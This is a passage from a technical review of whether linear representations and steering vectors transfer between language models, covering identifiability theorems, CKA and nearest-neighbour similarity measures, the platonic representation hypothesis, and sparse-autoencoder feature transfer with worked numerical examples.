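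The most serious limitation for steering is that these theorems cover only the final layer. The model converts that layer's activations into scores with a single matrix, which is why equal predictions yield linear equations. An activation from the middle of the network first passes through many nonlinear layers, so two models could compute the same outputs from quite different intermediate activations. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, as an open problem.

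### Recovering the factors behind the data

Two models might also be linearly related because both recover the same facts about the world. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) studies classifiers on data assumed to arise in a specific way. Each class has a centre on a sphere, and hidden variables, such as an object's colour and position, vary around the centre of their class. An unknown function turns these variables into an image, and different values always produce different images. If there are enough classes and their centres are sufficiently spread out, the final activations of a classifier that perfectly minimises the standard training loss are a linear transformation of the hidden variables.

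This result relates each model to the hidden variables behind its data, whereas Roeder and colleagues relate two models directly to each other. If f_A = Pz and f_B = Qz for the same hidden variables z, and P has an inverse, then f_B = QP⁻¹f_A. The two models need not make the same predictions, or even use the same labels, so this could be a mechanism for the platonic representation hypothesis. However, it is hard to check whether natural text arises in anything like the way the theorem assumes. The theorem also requires training to minimise the loss exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues warn that results of this kind may not hold for networks that do so only approximately.

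### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Bello and colleagues' claim extends to the middle layers but requires more assumptions. Under their Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis, if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine mapping from some layer of the source model approximately reproduces the activations at some layer of the target model, on any text of the kind they were trained on.

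They derive this from a universal set of features. Each text activates a few of the features, and the weighted sum of their vectors is a point u in a space with more dimensions than either model has. Each model compresses u with a matrix of its own:

s = P u + b and t = Q u + e

The mapping then comes from undoing the source's compression and applying the target's:

M = Q P⁺ and c = e − M b

P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none.

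Because u has more dimensions than s, P⁺ cannot recover all of u. It restores the part that the source model preserves and sets the rest to zero. M therefore reproduces the target's activations exactly only if they don't depend on the part of u that the source model loses. Bello and colleagues say "approximately", but their framework gives no bound on the error.

Suppose u has three coordinates, sentiment, formality and irony, and that the large model represents all three but the small model represents only the first two, (x, y). The mapping from large to small just drops the third number. In the other direction, the formula gives (x, y, 0). But if irony is correlated with sentiment in the anchor texts and averages −0.5x, least squares gives (x, y, −0.5x), which predicts the large model's activations better. This mapping also turns the small model's sentiment vector, (1, 0), into (1, 0, −0.5),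 so steering with it makes the large model less ironic as well as more positive.

No vector in the small model maps to irony alone. In general, a linear mapping from 2,304 dimensions to 3,584 leaves at least 1,280 independent directions that no source vector can map to. Bello and colleagues mention a different problem with narrow source models, that several mappings may fit equally well. That would happen only if the source model's activations didn't span its activation space. If they do span it, there is at most one exact mapping, and the greater risk is that there is none.

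The derivation also assumes that each text activates the same features with the same strength in both models. This assumption matters because there are more features than dimensions. Suppose both models represent three features by the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but B activates the third twice as strongly. A linear mapping would have to leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so it would also leave their sum, (1, 1), unchanged. But the third feature produces (2, 2) in B, so no linear mapping can relate the two models, even though they have identical features.

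The hypothesis therefore depends on assumptions close to its conclusion, and most of its support has to come from experiments, such as Bello and colleagues' transfers of steering vectors within a model family.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Probes and steering vectors need different translation rules because they are different kinds of object. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three meanings of the claim that a model represents a concept linearly. The step from "man" to "woman" may be parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", a linear formula may detect whether a text is English or French, or adding a vector may make the model write "queen" where it would have written "king". It gives one definition of linear representation for unembeddings and another for activations, and proves that the first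 corresponds to probing and the second to steering.

A small example shows why the best probe and the best steering vector can differ within one model. Suppose a text with sentiment a and formality b has the activation

a · (1, 0) + b · (1, 1) = (a + b, b)

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, where sentiment is the first minus the second and formality is the second. Adding (1, 0) raises sentiment by 1 and leaves formality unchanged, so (1, 0) is the steering vector for sentiment. A probe that reads sentiment subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding the probe's direction to the activation would raise sentiment by 2 and lower formality by 1.

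The probe and the steering vector would point in the same direction in better-chosen coordinates. If we write the activation as (a, b), both are (1, 0). However, a model's predictions do not determine which coordinates to use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying all unembeddings by an invertible matrix and all final activations by its inverse transpose leaves every prediction unchanged. Because this can change the angles between activations, an angle has no meaning for the model's behaviour until someone chooses how to measure it.

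Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, which makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as a word's language and its gender can. In the example, the causal inner product would make (1, 0) and (1, 1) orthogonal, which has the same effect as switching to the coordinates (a, b).

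*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that some choice of this kind is unavoidable, because no rule can turn probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. Doubling all activations shows why, since steering vectors must then double to keep their effect, while probes must halve to give the same scores. An inner product gives a rule that is consistent under rotations and, if only direction matters, under uniform rescaling.

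The case for the causal inner product is less certain. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that the orthogonality Park and colleagues report appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway, so finding that concepts are orthogonal is weak evidence that the model organises them this way. The distinction between reading a concept and changing it does not depend on this dispute.

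When a mapping is fitted only to reproduce the target model's activations, its error depends on how much the activations vary along each direction, not on how much that direction affects the output. A mapping could account for 99% of the variance in the target's activations and still miss the direction that controls refusal, if activations vary little along it. The problem is worse for Procrustes maps and neural networks, which may fit such a direction less accurately in order to fit a more variable one better. Ridge regression does not do this, because it fits each target coordinate separately.

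### From a mapping that exists to one that steers

Even if an exact affine relation exists, researchers have to estimate it from a limited sample, and a perfect fit to a small sample isn't evidence of a real relation. Yao and colleagues, drawing on Kornblith and colleagues (2019), point out that when the width is at least the number of inputs, a linear transformation can generally match any two sets of activations exactly. The fit would be just as good if the target's activations were random numbers. Researchers can rule out such a fit by testing the mapping on new texts, as Sudakov and colleagues did with their retrieval scores.

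Whether models converge also depends on which transformations are allowed when comparing their representations. If any invertible linear transformation is allowed, convergence is almost guaranteed on a small sample. If only rotations, reflections and shifts are allowed, models with different widths and training objectives will generally fail the test. Yao and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess the platonic representation hypothesis until its proponents specify which differences to ignore.

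A correct mapping of activations also does not guarantee that a translated vector will have the same effect. The effect is the same at the final layer if the two models make identical predictions and satisfy the diversity condition, because adding v in A and Mv in B then changes the log-odds of every pair of tokens by the same amount. In the middle layers, matching activations and predictions on ordinary texts shows only that the later layers of both models produce the same predictions from the activations those texts produce. Steering can push activations outside that range, where the later layers may respond differently.

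Suppose that ordinary texts give sentiment values between −1 and 1 in both imaginary models, and that the later layers respond in proportion to these values. Above 1, A's response keeps rising at the same rate, while B's levels off. Raising sentiment from 0 to 3 would then have three times as much effect in A as in B, but the difference would not show up on ordinary anchor texts. It would not show up in recovery either, because the effect of B's native vector would level off at the same point.

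## Measurements of similarity between models

Theory does not guarantee that the middle layers of two real language models are linearly related, so researchers have to measure how similar they are. Most of this work was designed to test the platonic representation hypothesis, not to study steering. The similarity scores it uses can be high when no good mapping between the layers exists, and low when an exact one does.

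### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different objectives, training data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event, and a network that learns enough from either images or text will come to represent the events behind them.

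The paper offers three conjectures about why representations converge. First, a representation that must work for many tasks has to meet more requirements, so training on many tasks leaves a network fewer representations to choose from. Second, larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data. If this tendency grows with size, large networks should reach similar solutions even though they could also represent many complicated ones.

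There is also an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and a suitable network, the dot product of two representations approaches

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. Suppose that every event has exactly one photograph and one caption. Photographs then occur together just as often as their captions do, so a vision model and a language model learn the same dot products, apart from the constant. One model's activations are then a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other's, so a Procrustes map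 between them would be exact.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun prove a theorem about networks that learn by predicting one observation's representation from that of another. Separately trained image and text models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the images and texts depict the same world and the training pairs for both link the same states of that world. However, real captions leave out much of what a photograph contains, and language models usually learn by predicting the next token. Balestriero and LeCun still call the general hypothesis an observation, because no such proof covers the models in which people have observed convergence.

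### Mutual nearest neighbours and CKA

Huh and colleagues measured similarity with mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they listed the k inputs with the closest activations in each model, then computed the share of neighbours common to the two lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairwise similarities, including those between unrelated inputs. With S and T as the centred activations of the source and target models, as in the ridge regression formula,

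CKA = ‖T Sᵀ‖² / (‖S Sᵀ‖ · ‖T Tᵀ‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine between two tables, one for each model, that hold the dot products of every pair of inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either model's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled.

Take four reviews in the imaginary model A, where the first number tracks sentiment and the second formality: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2). The nearest neighbour of each review has the same formality and the opposite sentiment. Model B turns (x, y) into (−y, 3x), so differences in sentiment become larger than differences in formality, and the nearest neighbour now has the same sentiment instead. With k = 1, the models share no neighbours at all. For CKA, the three matrices are

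T Sᵀ = [0 −4; 3 0], S Sᵀ = [1 0; 0 4], T Tᵀ = [4 0; 0 9]

which gives 25 / (√17 · √97), or 0.62. Yet the matrix [0 −1; 3 0] translates every steering vector from A to B exactly.

Two models' nearest neighbours can also match when no linear mapping between their activations works. Suppose each activation is a single number, and model A places two film reviews at 0 and 1, two recipes at 10 and 11, and two contracts at 20 and 21. Model B swaps the positions of the reviews and recipes. Every text keeps its nearest neighbour, but the step from reviews to recipes is +10 in A and −10 in B, while the step from recipes to contracts is +10 in A and +20 in B. The best linear fit from A to B halves every step, so the translated review-to-recipe vector would push B's reviews away from its recipes.

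| How B relates to A | Shared neighbours (k = 1) | CKA | Exact affine mapping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rotated, with one coordinate tripled | 0 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Two groups of texts swapped | 1 | 0.25 | No |

If two models have a CKA of exactly 1, a mapping between them is guaranteed to exist, because one model's activations on the tested inputs are a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. A score just below 1 guarantees much less, because the directions with the most variance dominate the score. If two models shared one coordinate with a variance of 100 and each had ten unrelated coordinates with a variance of 1, their CKA would be 0.999, but no steering vector along the unrelated coordinates could transfer.

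A single direction can also make CKA misleadingly low. If activations varied equally in 100 directions and B stretched just one of them enormously, CKA would fall towards 0.1 even though an exact affine mapping existed. This may matter in practice because trained transformers often have a few coordinates with extreme values.

### Language models compared with vision models

For their main test, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, then compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and better vision models shared more with language models. The highest score was 0.16 with k = 10.

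Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours (10 out of 1,023) by chance at any given pair of layers. A score of 0.16 is far above chance, but about 84% of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

Some of the gap probably comes from the captions. The team used a language model to summarise detailed image descriptions at different lengths, and longer captions gave higher alignment. This would be expected if short captions leave out information that the vision model has. The team also compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to each other.

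These results provide little evidence about steering between language models, because the main comparison is between language and vision models. Huh and colleagues also averaged activations over all the tokens in a caption, whereas researchers often record activations for steering at the last token. They found no strong alignment when they used only the last token, but they did find similar trends there after adding a prompt that asked what the image showed. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

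### Whether scores grow with scale by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. One reason is that larger models are wider. With a limited number of inputs, CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and it rises with the number of directions the activations vary in. For 1,024 inputs, pairing the two models' activations at random gives an average CKA of about 0.10 if each model's variance is spread over 100 directions, and 0.29 if it is spread over 300. The chance level for nearest-neighbour similarity depends only on the number of neighbours compared (k) and the number of inputs.

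The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair is more likely to have a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each input in one model was paired with a wrong one in the other, then recomputed the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold c that scores from shuffled data rarely exceeded. The calibrated score is (score − c) / (1 − c), or zero if the original score is below c. After calibration, the growth in similarity with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but it remained for shared neighbours. The distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which inputs are close to which.

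This weakens the case that steering vectors will become easier to transfer as models grow. It has less bearing on whether a vector can be transferred between two particular models, because that depends on how similar those two are rather than on whether similarity increases with size.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA. The pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the best score. For example, two small models might have a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. Two larger models might have a best CKA of 0.50, but one pair of their layers has such spread-out activations that the threshold rises to 0.30. Their calibrated score is 0.29, so the larger models appear less alike, even if chance could explain very little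 of the 0.50. Measuring shared neighbours avoids this problem because the chance level is the same at every layer.

In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layers in advance, at middle depth or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction after calibration. The loss of the trend in Gröger and colleagues' results is therefore not good evidence against global convergence, though Shi and colleagues' results don't establish it either.

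Shi and colleagues also prove that CKA can stay below 1 between models that are linearly related. They study a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Stretching the compressed activations doesn't change the output if the second matrix undoes the stretch. Under an idealised form of training, the random starting weights determine the stretch, so it differs between two runs regardless of the amount of training data. An affine mapping could still convert one run's activations into the other's exactly. Penalising large weights during training removes the difference in stretch. However, the team's experiments on networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions.

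The number of inputs also affects comparisons of nearest neighbours. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger sets of inputs, up to a million pairs, unless k grows in proportion. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share only coarse structure. However, with more inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are closer and harder to tell apart, so keeping k at 10 makes the test stricter. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this.

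Coarse agreement might be enough to transfer difference-of-means vectors, because they usually separate broad groups of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests. However, the groups must also be in corresponding positions relative to one another, as the recipe example shows.

### Shared relations and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by the two models' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs into one network. Between vision and language models, this overlap generally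 grew with capability, even after calibration.

They then required the lengths of shared links, or the distances to shared neighbours, to agree as well. Each shared pair of inputs counts with a weight of

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are the rescaled distances between the two inputs in each model, and a smaller τ is stricter. As τ fell, alignment weakened and its growth with capability flattened, for neighbours and trees alike. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations among inputs much more than on distances.

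But their stricter settings require almost exact agreement. If a distance is 10% longer in one model, the pair keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 but less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01, a setting they call moderate. Two models could fail this test and still be similar enough for a useful linear mapping. The evidence for global convergence is also weaker than it looks, because the overlap between minimum spanning trees mostly repeats the result for nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the vision and language models they tested.

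Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why neighbours match across networks better than distances do. They model an activation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. In this model, networks represent the same attributes of an input but may give them different strengths. Inputs that share many attributes are therefore close together in every good network, but the exact distance between them varies from one network to another.

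Differences in feature strength can rule out a linear mapping, as in the earlier example of two models with the same three features. If the ratio between the two models' strengths varies across inputs, no single matrix can correct for it, even when the attribute directions are independent.

Bangachev and colleagues also found that subtracting each model's average activation and normalising the lengths made activations more similar across models. Common words aligned better than rare ones, which they attribute to noisier representations of things that appear rarely in training. These results suggest that steering vectors should transfer better when they are fitted on centred activations and represent common concepts, though they did not test steering.

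### Untrained models can score higher than trained ones

A high similarity score need not come from anything the models have learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between the same architectures with random weights. The overlap in neighbours was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592).

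Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture, and that training makes models less similar as each develops its own way of computing answers. The platonic representation hypothesis would suggest the opposite. Their finding means that CKA alone cannot predict whether steering vectors will transfer. Untrained models have no sentiment or refusal behaviour to steer, and even among trained models, similarity has sometimes failed to predict whether steering works.

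It is less clear whether training makes models less alike, because the average for trained models hides large differences between layers. The middle layers of trained models reached a CKA of 0.944. Similarity was also high (0.875) before the point where a probe could first tell whether the model would answer correctly, but only 0.274 after it. The low overall average may therefore come mainly from the late layers. Usama and Chang expect interpretability findings about how models process their input to carry over to other models, but not findings about late-layer reasoning. If so, a steering vector from an early or middle layer would be more likely to transfer than one from near the output.

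They also tested whether shared information affects behaviour. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly did the same for another model with 66% accuracy, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a broader test. Because the probe's advantage was so small, this is a weak test of shared representations in general, but it illustrates how models can share information that has little influence on their behaviour.

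Landau and Keren (2026) make a related philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. An internal state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, and correlation alone cannot settle whether it represents only dogs or both dogs and badly lit horses. They argue that settling this requires looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. Similarity scores don't measure that use, but steering experiments can test it.

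### Directions between inputs

For steering, the most relevant measurement is whether the step from one input to another points the same way in two models. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, tested this in 25 vision models and 19 language models. They reduced the activations to a common number of dimensions and rescaled them so that every direction had the same variance, a step known as whitening. Then they fitted a Procrustes map on one set of inputs and used a separate set to compute

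cos(a_i − a_j, b_i − b_j)

where a and b are the two models' aligned activations for inputs i and j. They did this for single images or captions, and also for concepts, representing each concept by the average activation of its members.

| Models compared | Steps between single inputs | Steps between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
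| One vision, one language model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Untrained models scored close to zero, unlike in Usama and Chang's test. Testing on separate inputs also rules out overfitting as the only cause of high scores. The agreement held for models of unequal ability, with Llama3-8B and the much smaller Bloomz-560M scoring 0.61 on single inputs.

A step between two concept averages is a difference of means, so these scores can be read almost directly as predictions for steering. With a cosine of 0.91, a translated vector of length 1 would have a component of 0.91 along the native vector and 0.41 perpendicular to it. With a cosine of 0.49, the perpendicular component would be 0.87, larger than the component along the native vector.

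Shang and colleagues call their alignment rigid, but they whiten the activations first, which removes differences in stretch between the models. In the four-review example, whitening would undo B's tripling of sentiment, and the steps would match perfectly even though CKA is 0.62. The results therefore support an affine mapping rather than a Procrustes map on the original activations. To steer a real model, researchers would also have to reverse the whitening in the target, which could widen or narrow the angle between the translated and native vectors.

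The team found that the differences between inputs' positions agree across models much better than the positions themselves do (0.91 against 0.36 for concepts in language models). This is partly because they added each model's average activation back before comparing positions. That average cancels when one position is subtracted from another, as does the constant in an affine mapping.

The concepts were also mostly things that appear in photographs, such as dogs and cats. It is unclear from this test whether the directions for refusal or uncertainty match as well, particularly if they vary little in ordinary text and the reduction to fewer dimensions discards them. Training can also change directions. After ten rounds of fine-tuning on image classification, the deep layers of the vision model CLIP scored only 0.72 when compared with the original model, so a vector might need translating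 even between a model and its fine-tuned version.

Shang and colleagues did not test the effect of adding any of these vectors to a model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* takes a different approach, comparing how sensitive models' outputs are to changes in their activations.

### Translating embeddings without paired data

All of these comparisons require knowing which activations in the two models belong to the same input. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that translates text embeddings, here meaning single vectors that represent whole texts, from one model's space into another's. It learns from two collections of embeddings without information about which ones match.

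Finding a mapping without paired data is possible only if the two collections have similar shapes that fit together in just one way. The four anchors used earlier, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), form a square that looks the same after a quarter turn, so the sentiment direction could not be identified from their shape alone. Real collections are less symmetrical. Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence might make it possible to find mappings without paired data, and vec2vec is evidence for this in text embeddings.

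Unpaired translation has to rely on the structure of each space, so its success is stronger evidence that the structures agree than the success of a mapping fitted on pairs. However, text embedding models usually learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, so their spaces are more likely to agree than the middle layers of two chat models. Because the translator is a neural network, its success does not imply that a linear mapping would work. An unpaired method has little practical use for steering vectors, because anyone who can record the activations of both models can run the same texts through them.

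## Feature dictionaries and shared features

Scores such as CKA compare how two models represent the same inputs, but they don't identify which features the models share, because every activation mixes many features. Sparse autoencoders separate these features, so researchers can match individual features between models or transfer them from one to the other.

### What a sparse autoencoder makes testable

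A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One such dictionary for Pythia-70m has 32,768 features for activations of 512 numbers, and uses 16 of them for any one token. Each feature has a reading direction r, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation s, and a writing direction v, which it adds to the reconstruction:

f = σ(r · s + b)

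s ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant

The number b is a learned offset, and σ sets weak responses to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most features at zero. The reading direction works like a probe and the writing direction like a steering vector.

The linear representation hypothesis is about directions within one model. If two models also share features, dictionaries trained separately on each model should contain features that respond to the same tokens. A single linear mapping should then take each shared feature's writing direction in one model to the writing direction of the matching feature in the other.

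### Matching features between models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for shared features in pairs of models with the same tokenizer. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they ran about 22,500 tokens of web text through both models and paired each feature with the feature in the other model's dictionary whose activation correlated most closely with its own. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

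They then compared the writing directions of the remaining pairs in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures the canonical correlation between the main dimensions of the two sets, with 1 as a perfect score. The other method measures whether pairs of features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For layer 11 of the smaller Gemma and layer 21 of the larger, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 after they shuffled the pairs. Agreement on distances was only 0.195, though shuffling reduced it to 0.0004.

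Given the shuffled score, overfitting cannot explain the 0.70. A linear mapping between the features that stretches some directions much more than others would explain the gap between the two measures. This would favour affine mappings over Procrustes maps.

Middle layers matched best, and the first layer did no better than chance. Some groups of related features also matched well. In two Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. But in two Gemma models, 21 country features scored 0.39 against 0.17, and the difference was not statistically significant.

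These results describe the fifth of features that were easiest to match. The matching also required a shared word among the strongest tokens, which favours features tied to particular words. The results are therefore weaker evidence about abstract features, such as one that represents whether a request is harmful.

### How much depends on the dictionaries

When a feature has no counterpart in another model, the reason may be the dictionary rather than the model, because even two dictionaries trained on the same model can differ. Lan and colleagues trained two on Pythia-70m with the same 100 million tokens but different random seeds. Their average SVCCA at matching layers was 0.376, well below the score for the two Gemma models. A dictionary trained on 8.2 billion tokens from another dataset had almost nothing in common with one of the team's own at two of the six layers. This instability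 is not inevitable, since two dictionaries trained with different seeds on a much smaller model, itself trained on children's stories, scored 0.94.

Two models trained on similar web text may also have matching features for the names of months simply because those names are common and distinctive. As a control, Lan and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights (apart from its embeddings) and compared them with dictionaries for the trained model. Only about 1% of feature pairs passed the filters, and their similarity was very low.

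This control has two weaknesses. With its own dictionaries, trained on relatively little text, the team kept only 2% to 4% of pairs even between trained models, so the fall to 1% is modest. The control also compares a trained model with an untrained one. Only a comparison between two untrained models, like Usama and Chang's, would show how many matches come from the text and the architecture alone.

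### Moving a dictionary to a larger model

Researchers can transfer a feature dictionary from one model to another and test how well it works there, instead of matching two finished dictionaries. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred dictionaries from smaller to larger models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They fitted affine mappings in both directions on 180,000 samples of web text.

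They first tested the mappings by stitching the small model's early layers to the large model's later ones. For GPT-2, the combined network had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium, so the larger model's later layers could use the mapped activations but did not improve on the small model's predictions. For Gemma, the combined loss was 3.28, much worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

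To transfer the dictionary, Chen and colleagues map the large model's activation down to the small model, apply the dictionary, and map the reconstruction back up. Together, these steps form an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the large model. If M is the upward matrix and N the downward one, each of the dictionary's reading directions r becomes Nᵀ r, as a probe would, and each writing direction v becomes M v, as a steering vector would.

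In the imaginary models used earlier, (x, y) in A becomes (−y, 3x) in B. A sentiment feature that reads and writes (1, 0) in A would therefore read (0, ⅓) and write (0, 3) in B. It still responds with strength x, so it writes (0, 3x), which is the sentiment part of B's activation.

With no further training, the transferred dictionaries were much worse than the originals:

| Transfer | Variance the original misses in the small model | Variance the transferred copy misses in the large model |
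|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 42% |

Some loss was unavoidable, because a linear mapping from a narrower model cannot reach every direction in a wider one.

The transferred dictionary was more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160m, it reached about 90% of explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than a dictionary trained from scratch, counting the computation used to fit the mapping. Its features also changed direction less during training than features that started from random directions, which suggests many were already close to their final directions.

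The saving of up to 50% assumes that someone has already trained the small model's dictionary and collected the activations. Training a dictionary for Pythia-70m takes about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, while a 50% saving on Pythia-160m's dictionary is about 6 × 10¹⁶. Training the small dictionary only to speed up the large one would therefore use more computation than it saved. For small dictionaries, the computation needed for the mapping could also cancel the saving.

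### Probes and language steering

Chen and colleagues also applied the mappings to individual directions. A probe trained on Pythia-70m's activations and mapped to Pythia-160m classified texts about as accurately as a probe trained on Pythia-160m, averaged over eight datasets. Probes built from a few transferred dictionary features beat probes built from randomly chosen features on most datasets, but did poorly on those about programming code and language until the team retrained the probes. Retraining shows that the transferred features contain the necessary information, but not that the two models use it in the same way.

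The steering experiments tried to make Gemma models answer English prompts in 20 other European languages. Each steering vector was the mean activation on text in the target language minus the mean activation on English text. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language, with the mean over all 20 languages calculated from the published results.

| Language | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
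|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

German transferred almost perfectly in both directions, but Czech hardly transferred at all. The averages overstate transfer into the 9B model because several of that model's own vectors failed. For example, the 9B model's own French vector produced French in only 9% of answers, while the one transferred from the 2B model produced it in 69%, which shows that the 9B model could be steered into French.

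Languages that were more common in the web text tended to transfer better. The anchor data came from the same text, so the failures may have occurred because that data contained little Czech or Greek, rather than because the models differ. A further test on chat models, using instructions about answer format, gave weaker results.

### Which features keep their role

A feature that transfers should affect the large model's predictions as it did the small model's. To measure this, Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's strength at a token by how much the direction it writes favours the token that came next. They correlated these products between the original feature and its transferred copy.

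They also separated features that respond to structure from those that respond to meaning. A language model rewrote each sentence five times, keeping its structure but changing its content, so that a list of fruit might become a list of animals. The team called a feature structural if it responded to every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would, and semantic if it responded only to some, as a feature for food would.

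Structural features transferred fairly consistently between the two GPT-2 models, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use many of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings that have no equivalent in the small model. If so, it would be hard to predict whether a steering vector for a particular concept will transfer. However, the classification is rough, because a feature that responds to nearly every sentence counts as structural whatever it represents. The mapping may fit such features better because they appear so often in the anchor data.

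A few features have a known function. Entropy features write long vectors that lie mostly outside the directions in which the final matrix distinguishes between tokens, so they affect the model's confidence more than its choice of word. Two entropy features from GPT-2 small kept both properties after transfer. Another feature switches off an attention head by directing its attention to the marker at the start of the text. The transferred feature did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but also had the opposite effect on attention elsewhere in that model. Three examples are too few to show that features with known functions transfer in general.

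### Translating a vector through a crosscoder

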